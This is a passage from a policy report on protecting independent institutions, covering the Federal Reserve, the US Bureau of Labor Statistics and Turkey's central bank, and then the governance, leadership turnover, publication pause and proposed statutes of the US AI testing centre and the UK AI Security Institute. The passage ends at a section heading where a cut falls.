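A government can also weaken a central bank's independence without changing the law, by appointing a more compliant governor. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000 and identified those with political motives. Inflation and expected inflation were both higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons. This method improves on counting turnover because it separates routine retirements from political replacements.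 It still cannot isolate the governor's influence, because a government that wants a compliant governor probably also wants to spend more than it can raise in taxes.

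## Attempts to remove protected officials in the United States and Turkey

A government that wants a more compliant central bank usually waits for a vacancy. The presidents of Turkey and the United States have recently tried to create vacancies by removing officials before their terms ended. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors in under two years. Donald Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a weak jobs report. He also tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, but as of August 2026 had not succeeded after a year of trying. Both US officials had fixed terms, but only the Federal Reserve governor was protected from dismissal, and judges were willing to enforce that protection.

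### How the law protects the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the US central bank. The president nominates the seven governors on its board, and the Senate confirms them. A full term lasts 14 years, and one term expires every two years, so a president who serves four years fills only two seats unless governors leave early. The president can remove a governor only "for cause", a phrase the law does not define. The chair is one of the seven governors and serves a four-year term as chair, separate from the 14-year term as governor.

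The committee that sets interest rates has 12 members: the Fed's seven governors and five of the heads of its regional banks, which commercial banks own. A president whose allies held four of the seven board seats would control the board but not the committee. However, the board must approve the appointment of regional heads, so a majority there could eventually change the committee too.

The Fed also does not depend on Congress for annual funding. It earns interest on the bonds it holds, and the board covers its own costs by charging the regional banks. Even when the Fed ran losses for several years from 2022, it did not have to ask Congress for money. Hungary's government cut off its fiscal council's funding, but a hostile government cannot easily do that to the Fed, so it has more reason to target the Fed's leaders.

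### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

President Biden appointed the economist Lisa Cook to the Federal Reserve Board in 2022, and Cook's current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Trump called for Cook's resignation less than half an hour later and announced Cook's dismissal on 25 August. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

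Trump had been demanding lower interest rates for months. He had appointed two of the sitting governors and was about to fill a third seat. Replacing Cook would have given him a fourth appointee on the seven-member board.

Pulte alleged that Cook had claimed two homes as a principal residence in 2021 to get cheaper loans. Cook's lawyer replied that Cook had mostly lived in the Michigan home, and that describing the other, a flat in Atlanta, as a principal residence was an isolated mistake. Cook had told the same lender two months earlier that the flat was a holiday home, according to The Journal's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor*. Cook denied fraud and called the accusation a "manufactured pretext" for punishing Cook for refusing to give in on interest rates, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*.

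Trump wanted to remove Cook before the Fed's September meeting on interest rates, according to PBS's *Supreme Court lets Lisa Cook remain as a Federal Reserve governor*. A judge blocked the dismissal on 9 September, and an appeals court let that order stand on 15 September, in time for Cook to attend the meeting. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* records that on 1 October the Supreme Court let Cook stay until it could hear the case in January.

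These temporary orders mattered more to Cook than a final victory years later would have. The government argued that courts could not reinstate a dismissed governor while her lawsuit was pending. On that view, a president could remove a governor unlawfully, install a replacement and at worst owe back pay. In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four, because accepting it would have let a president keep a governor out of office for long periods without good cause.

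The majority also rejected the government's arguments that only the president could judge whether there was cause and that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence would do. The Court held that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Judges should ask whether the accusation is real evidence of unfitness or an excuse to find someone "more congenial". But the Court also rejected Cook's narrower definition, under which private conduct before taking office could never count, so a president can still search an official's past for grounds for removal.

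The Court decided the case on procedural grounds. The law entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet those requirements. The majority did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether they would justify dismissal if they were, and it said Trump could try again to remove her.

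Trump did so within weeks. Real Estate News (2026) quoted a letter of 5 August in which the White House cited the ruling and told Cook, "This is your opportunity to respond". The Journal reported that the letter largely repeated the old allegations. Cook's lawyers answered three weeks later that Trump had no legal basis to remove her. AP's *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* (2026) noted that no court had yet considered the fraud charge itself.

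Trump also set up a committee to examine the allegations, according to CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud*. In the closest precedent, more than a century ago, President William Howard Taft convened a formal inquiry before firing two members of a board that valued imported goods. Campbell (2026) reported in *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft* that Taft is the only president to have completed a for-cause removal.

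For-cause protection thus gave Cook time and a hearing but no guarantee of keeping the job. It also forced the government to give written reasons, which a judge can compare with the evidence. Cook still spent a year fighting a fraud accusation, and the other governors could see that the same might happen to them. The majority warned that an official who could be dismissed over any past misstep would have that in mind when voting.

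### Jerome Powell and the change of chair

Trump appointed Jerome Powell as Fed chair in 2018 and soon regretted it. During 2025 Trump insulted Powell, threatened to dismiss him and criticized the rising cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. In January 2026 Powell said that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his Senate testimony about the renovation. Powell said the real reason for the threat was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished.

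Powell's four-year term as chair ended in May 2026, so Trump did not have to prove cause to replace him with Kevin Warsh, a former governor. Chairs usually leave the board when they step down, but Powell stayed on as an ordinary governor, which denied Trump another vacancy. His term as governor runs until January 2028. Williams (2026) warned in *Who really controls the Fed board?* that his staying could also lead to a power struggle, since few explicit rules govern how the board runs itself.

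In June the Fed's rate committee voted 12–0 against the interest-rate cut Trump was demanding. *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady* (Kuttner 2026) took the vote as a sign of Warsh's independence, but it is weak evidence because high inflation would have made a cut hard to defend. The Fed's three cuts in late 2025 do not show that it had given in to Trump either, since the job market was weakening at the time.

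### What remains of Humphrey's Executor

On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court took away similar protection from the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers. The FTC's five commissioners had seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities.

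The Court had upheld the same FTC wording in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed the commissioner William Humphrey, who then died, and his executor sued for unpaid salary. The Court held that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the president's executive power. Congress relied on the decision for 90 years when it set up independent agencies.

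In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be free to dismiss anyone who exercises it, and that voters would otherwise not know whom to blame for bad government. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which the majority considered executive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that other commissions with such powers have probably lost their protection too.

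The part of the old decision that survives lets Congress protect the leaders of a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". The majority wrote that Congress can create independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier case that treated gathering information as a possible example of such help. But the majority declined to say exactly where executive power begins.

### Why the Fed is an exception

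The Fed regulates banks, which looks as executive as anything the FTC does. The majority in Cook's case relied on history to distinguish the two. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and left them largely in the hands of directors whom the president could not control. The majority saw the Fed as their successor and held that all three rested on the principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference. It also openly considered that leaving the Fed's status uncertain could unsettle the economy, and saw no reason to take that risk.

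Members of the Court objected to both reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and that the Fed's founders had looked to Europe for a model. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found the ruling in "serious tension" with the one on the FTC, according to Talking Points Memo, and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The history seems a weak basis for treating the Fed's present powers so differently from the FTC's. The economic argument is stronger, but it explains why judges would want an exception more than it shows that the Constitution contains one.

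A new agency could not easily claim the same exception, because it would have no eighteenth-century predecessor. Placing it inside the Fed might not help either. The majority said in a footnote that it was not approving any further regulatory powers, with little connection to monetary policy, that Congress might give the Fed.

### What this means for a new US assessor

If Congress created an AI regulator and allowed the president to dismiss its head only for cause, the courts would probably strike out that restriction. Such protection for a single director would have been vulnerable even before 2026, because the Supreme Court rejected it for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. In these cases the Court has normally removed only the restriction and left the rest of the law in force, so the agency would keep its duties and powers, but the president could fire its head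 at will.

An assessor that only tests models and publishes results would have a better case for protecting its leaders from dismissal, since it would neither write rules nor punish anyone. However, DLA Piper (2026) reports that the three dissenting justices listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose leaders the president could now dismiss. That board investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine companies or write safety rules. Dissenters have an incentive to make a ruling sound sweeping, and the majority did not rule on the board. Even so, an assessor's lack of regulatory power may not be enough to protect its leaders.

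The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An assessor needs information from private companies, but a stronger legal power to make them hand over models could also strengthen the president's claim to control the assessor.

Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the assessor in its own branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him or her. An AI assessor set up the same way could test, report and advise, but it could not order a company to withdraw an AI model, because the Supreme Court has barred Congress since 1986 from giving executive tasks to an official whom Congress can remove. The assessor would also depend on whichever party controlled Congress.

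### The statistics chief and the jobs report

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the official US figures on jobs and prices. It sets no policy, so it resembles an AI assessor more closely than the Fed does. Its commissioner has a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and the law does not require a reason for removal. In Cook's case, the Supreme Court described such a term as only "a ceiling".

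Erika McEntarfer, an economist who had spent her career in government statistics, became commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in January 2024 after the Senate confirmed her 86–8. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 in total. Trump claimed without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers to make him look bad, and fired McEntarfer the same day.

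Large revisions are a normal result of how the bureau works. It surveys employers each month, publishes a first estimate before all of them have replied, and updates it twice to include late answers. The commissioner does not compile the estimate and sees it only when it is nearly ready for release. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in 2019, called the dismissal groundless.

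The bureau kept publishing bad news. Its next report, released on schedule in September, showed 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss. A few days later the bureau estimated that the economy had created 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than previously reported. Any distortion of the figures by McEntarfer's staff would therefore mostly have made the economy look too strong.

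The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 did the most damage to the data that autumn. The bureau could not survey households in October, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. It also published no consumer price index for October. Its staff had been shrinking since early 2025 because of a hiring freeze and early departures, and it had already stopped collecting prices in a few cities. These cuts began before the dismissal, so they were not punishment for the July report, but they left the bureau less able to defend its figures.

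William Wiatrowski, the deputy commissioner, took over temporarily. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had harshly criticised the bureau and suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. Several economists, including some conservatives, said Antoni was unqualified. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau, which eased fears that a political ally would take control.

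Firing the commissioner did not visibly change the numbers, probably because no commissioner can easily change them. Hundreds of staff handle the survey, the methods are public, and the bureau announces its release dates far in advance, so a missing or odd report would be obvious at once. An AI assessor that decides case by case which models to test and when to publish would have less protection. Its staff could respond to a dismissal by quietly choosing safer topics, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

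### Turkey's central bank governors

Until 2018 Turkish law gave the central bank governor a five-year term and allowed dismissal only on narrow grounds. In July of that year Turkey moved to a presidential system, and a decree deleted the five-year term from the central bank law. Other decrees let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint and replace senior officials, including the governor, without parliament. Erdoğan held that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists believe they reduce it.

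Erdoğan removed the first governor, Murat Çetinkaya, in July 2019 and said afterwards that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut interest rates. The central bank law still listed narrow grounds for dismissal, but no court kept Çetinkaya in office, whereas American judges later did so for Cook. Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled key parts of the 2018 change only in 2024, when the bank had its sixth governor since the change.

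| Governor | In office | How the governor left | Main interest rate, start to end | Annual inflation near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 – July 2019 | Dismissed | 7.5% to 24% | 16% |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 – November 2020 | Dismissed | 24% to 10.25% | 12% |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 – March 2021 | Dismissed | 10.25% to 19% | 16% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 – June 2023 | Replaced after an election | 19% to 8.5% | 40% |
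| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 – February 2024 | Resigned | 8.5% to 45% | 65% |

Ağbal lost the job two days after raising the interest rate by two percentage points, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened. Kavcıoğlu held rates until September 2021, then began cutting them even though inflation was close to 20 per cent. The lira collapsed that autumn, imports became much more expensive, and inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022.

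Energy prices and the pandemic pushed up inflation everywhere, but in the euro area it peaked at just under 11 per cent, so most of Turkey's inflation above that level probably had domestic causes. Erdoğan changed course after winning re-election in May 2023 and let Erkan raise rates sharply. Erkan's successor, Fatih Karahan, raised the rate again, to 50 per cent. Inflation was still above 30 per cent for most of 2025, so the effects of the earlier policy continued after the governors who carried it out had left.

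Counting how often governors change, as Cukierman and colleagues did, would correctly identify Turkey as a country with weak central bank independence, but it would miss the worst period, under Kavcıoğlu. He lasted longer than Uysal, Ağbal or Erkan, probably because he delivered the interest rate cuts Erdoğan wanted.

Erdoğan also replaced the head of the national statistics agency in January 2022, weeks after the agency had reported inflation of 36 per cent, then a 19-year high. Later that year the agency stopped publishing the average prices of individual goods, which outsiders had used to check its index. A group of independent Turkish economists put inflation in October 2022 at 185 per cent, more than twice the official figure. Their method may overstate inflation, but the missing price data made the dispute harder to settle. The BLS, by contrast, did not reduce what outsiders could check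 after its head was removed.

### How common pressure is, and what it costs

Open dismissals are rare, and most political pressure stops short of them. For *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), the economist Carola Binder searched country reports from two commercial research firms that brief investors on political risks, and recorded each reported case of a government pressing its central bank. The data cover 118 central banks from 2010. In an average year, about 10 per cent of them faced pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence also faced pressure.

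Binder also found that inflation tended to be higher and more persistent after pressure, though the same governments may also have been overspending. The count of pressure cases is probably too low, because analysts may not hear about some of them, such as a private phone call to a governor who then gives way.

In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel of the University of Maryland used the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 to record some of those private contacts, including meetings and calls with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts and Bill Clinton had six. A contact is not necessarily pressure, because a president may want advice during a crisis.

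To separate the two, Drechsel used Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election, which is documented in recordings and diaries from the time. Drechsel built a statistical model of the economy that included the number of contacts, and required it to attribute the surge in contacts in late 1971 mainly to political pressure. Drechsel could then estimate what usually followed such pressure.

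Drechsel found that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raised the price level by more than 8 per cent in the long run. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 0.8 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Drechsel found no lasting gain in output, which is what the theory of inflation bias predicts once people understand the policy.

The size of the estimate depends heavily on one episode, Nixon's pressure on Burns. In August 1971 Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold and froze wages and prices, and both decisions affected later inflation. Trump's attacks may also work differently because they are public. Investors can see them, and a chair who gives way risks looking weak, whereas Nixon pressured Burns mostly in private. Burns lowered interest rates even though he had the same legal protection as Cook, and Nixon never dismissed him.

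## The US government's AI testing centre

Unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's AI testing centre has no founding statute. Congress has given it some money but has never set out its duties or said who may dismiss its head. Two administrations have therefore been able to found it, rename it twice, change its mission and replace its leaders without a vote in Congress.

### From safety institute to standards centre

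The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department placed the institute inside NIST, its standards agency. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a White House aide and a "driving force" behind Biden's executive order on AI, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. The centre was therefore already close to the White House under Biden.

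Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly left in February. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that month that the new administration was targeting the institute in its mass firing of probationary employees, recent hires who are easier to dismiss. The institute's staff were not invited to the February AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

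Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was little more than a year old. They still had their jobs in early March, and Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. The institute therefore owed its survival partly to the industry whose models it tested. One company in that industry, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute. Its owner, Elon Musk, was also behind DOGE, the cost-cutting drive that threatened the staff's jobs.

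In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. According to a summary by SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, the centre's new priorities were to be the industry's main point of contact in government, help companies develop voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its staff.

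The change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggested. The trade outlet FedScoop judged that the centre's main role was "more or less the same", since it would still test what AI systems can do and where they are vulnerable. A new government is entitled to say that it cares more about security than about other AI risks. But the new mission also includes the awkward second task of defending American companies against foreign regulation.

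The second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, probably had little to do with the centre itself. An executive order had instructed the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

### What the centre tests

The centre can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, and the centre renegotiated the older two to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow joint research and tests before and after a model's release. Later in May the Commerce Department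 removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

The clearest recent example of the centre's work is a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The two bodies published their results a week later, shortly before Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

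They first measured how far Kimi K3 could get in turning known software flaws into working attacks, using 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable downloadable model for cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 never reached the most dangerous stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

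In the second test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

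For this comparison, the testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most that each model could do. Ordinary customers cannot do this, and testers normally need the developer's help, so a company that dislikes the results could obstruct the next test by refusing to help.

The centre's best-known published evaluations have all been of Chinese models. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and in November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but behind the leading American ones. The public learns less about its tests of American models. Transformer noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found fewer, or the companies may have kept its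 findings private.

The US centre has less money than its British counterpart. Roll Call reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the Associated Press put the British institute's budget at about eight times that. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one, because it counts a further $5 million a year that the US centre has borrowed from a federal technology fund. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The American team is nonetheless widely respected, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on keeping models aligned with human intentions.

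### Three leaders between April and July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. Burns was out after four days. The department publicly named Chris Fall as the next director. An unnamed Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The reason is less well documented. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's anonymous sources gave a milder version, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork. The Post's account is plausible because the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense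 Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk".

Recent work for a company that the centre tests is a fair reason to question a candidate. But Burns's time at Anthropic was known, and officials could have raised it before they chose him. A required hearing, like the one the British Parliament's Treasury Committee holds for the OBR's leaders, would have brought the question up in public before he started.

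Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on the record to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and an unnamed official added that his appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned that the appointment was temporary in the April statement that Mitchell quoted. Some critics have since claimed that the White House forced Fall out as well, but the evidence for that is much weaker than it is for Burns.

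Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director while continuing to run the rest of the agency. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not named one more than fifteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its story in November. The OBR and Canada's budget office also had long vacancies in 2026, even though both are established by statute.

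### The pause in publication

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also invited companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. This overlapped with the centre's existing work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that CISA had the capacity to help, because it had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

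A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, amid fears that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

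The centre's output since then is broadly consistent with the report, although the centre did not stop publishing completely. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July, six weeks after the reported instruction, and was still the latest model evaluation in NIST's news listings in early December. The centre has released other work, including advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extent to which AI helps someone carry out a task. It is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

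The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad, at least by December. The centre still publishes advice on how to test models, but since July it has released no new results for any particular model. Such results are the publications most likely to embarrass a company or the government. Its only such release since June was a joint report with the British, which showed a Chinese model trailing American ones. It is not publicly known whether the British involvement or the finding helped the report get published.

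Officials had a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But the Kimi K3 assessment included scores, methods and limitations without instructions for an attack, so the danger is a stronger reason to withhold some details than to withhold every report.

Members of both parties objected, and the objections began before August, which is when the Associated Press says Congress started asking questions. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. In the letter, published by his office (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that American businesses had learned from them about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

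On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors China's Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the leadership changes, the missing web page and the halt to publication. Khanna added that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". That phrase allowed the administration to decide that publication was not appropriate. Neither letter was legally binding.

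### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press's November story that the centre informally reports to a White House office is based on accounts from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Formally, the centre is still part of NIST. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed to the president's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

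If the account is right, the informality of the transfer matters as much as its destination. A formal transfer would produce an order that Congress could examine and outsiders could criticise. Under an informal arrangement, it is hard to find out whether anyone asked for a change to a report, or who did.

The dispute over Anthropic's models earlier in the year gives some support to the view that closeness to the president would bring the centre prominence and money. According to Transformer, Fall received a briefing on what the models could do and held technical meetings with Anthropic, and the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline. Yet the centre's evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, and an office that worked daily with the president's aides might have had more.

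Being heard in private would make the centre a more useful adviser but would not make its public findings more credible. If the centre published nothing about a new model, outsiders could not tell whether it had found no problem or had reported one only to the White House. In November the centre's budget was still $10 million, as the hoped-for money had not arrived.

### Three proposals for a statute

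Members of Congress from both parties want to write the centre into law. The most ambitious proposal is part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft of nearly 270 pages on AI policy. Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, whose current text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Young and Cantwell (2026) proposed a third version in the Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

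| | Great American AI Act (draft) | H.R. 9363 | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST | No separate head; NIST's director sets up the centre |
| Term | None | None | None |
| Limits on dismissal | None | None | None |
| Money authorised | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–32 | None in the section on the centre |
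| Yearly report to Congress | From the centre's director | From the commerce secretary | From NIST's director, on the work of an outside consortium |
| Test results | No duty to publish | The director may publish | No duty to publish; NIST's director may release aggregated, anonymised information |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Passed committee in June; not law | Not law |

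None of the three specifies when the director may be dismissed. Under American law, an official who appoints someone can usually dismiss that person at will unless Congress provides otherwise. Lutnick could therefore replace a director within days of the appointment, as the department did with Burns. Omitting dismissal rules does avoid a court fight over whether Congress can protect such an official from dismissal by the president. The Senate bill would make permanent something close to the July 2026 arrangement, with NIST's director in charge of the centre.

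Both House texts require that the centre's director be included in White House discussions of AI policy and allow the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would give the centre a formal way to reach the president's advisers, which it lacked during the dispute over Anthropic's models. The draft has the director write the yearly report to Congress, but H.R. 9363 assigns it to the commerce secretary, who could leave out what the centre would have included.

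H.R. 9363 would let the director publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", but would not require publication. A director who can be fired at will may hesitate to publish. Under both House texts, the centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had given it, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. These protections may encourage companies to cooperate, but they would also let a company block publication of the evidence behind an unfavourable result.

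The draft goes furthest on access. Developers of the most advanced models would have to tell the centre within 15 days about incidents such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. They could be fined up to $1 million for each day they broke the rules. The centre would also license private auditors and receive their audit results. But its own tests would still depend on developers' cooperation, because the section setting out its duties gives it no power to demand a model. H.R. 9363 provides only for voluntary agreements with developers.

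These texts only authorise the money. Congress would still have to provide it in a separate spending law each year, and could provide less. Obernolte called the $20 million in H.R. 9363 "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The draft would let the centre charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the proceeds without further approval, making it less dependent on yearly votes. But the fees could make it reliant on industry, a risk Quintyn and Taylor described for bank supervisors.

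The expiry dates also weaken the statutes, because the centre would lose its legal basis if Congress did nothing, even if nobody had the votes to repeal the law. If H.R. 9363 became law at the end of 2026, it would lapse in late 2031, about three months into the last year for which it authorises money. The Senate bill sets no expiry date for the centre, but it gives the centre the vaguest job, which is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI.

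Obernolte and Trahan released their draft for comment in June, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that the draft would override many state laws on AI development. By July, according to Transformer, that provision had alienated most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June. None of the three had become law by early December 2026. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to introduce new bills.

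## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more money and staff than the American centre, and both Conservative and Labour governments have backed it. Its legal protection is hardly better than the centre's, and it too needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. These weaknesses mattered little while the British government and the AI companies both wanted the institute to succeed, but in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models from it.

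### A body that ministers made and remade

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute took over from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had set up earlier that year. Its founding document was *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the science ministry (DSIT). Ministers presented the paper to Parliament, but MPs did not have to vote on it. The institute had three tasks: to test advanced models, do basic research on making AI safe, and exchange information with companies, researchers and other governments.

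DSIT also said the institute would not regulate companies, declare any AI system safe, or be responsible for decisions to release a model. Developers would share information with it voluntarily.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, changed the institute's name and remit in February 2025, announcing the new name at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although DSIT had listed biased outputs and discrimination among its early testing priorities in 2023. Kyle also wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source,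 and that he had launched a team inside it to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

Most of this was legitimate goal-setting. Kyle gave reasons in public, said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and kept possible harm from the models themselves within the institute's remit. But Onwurah's committee received the explanation after the decision, and a later minister could drop a subject in the same way because the findings had become awkward.

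### The move to the Cabinet Office

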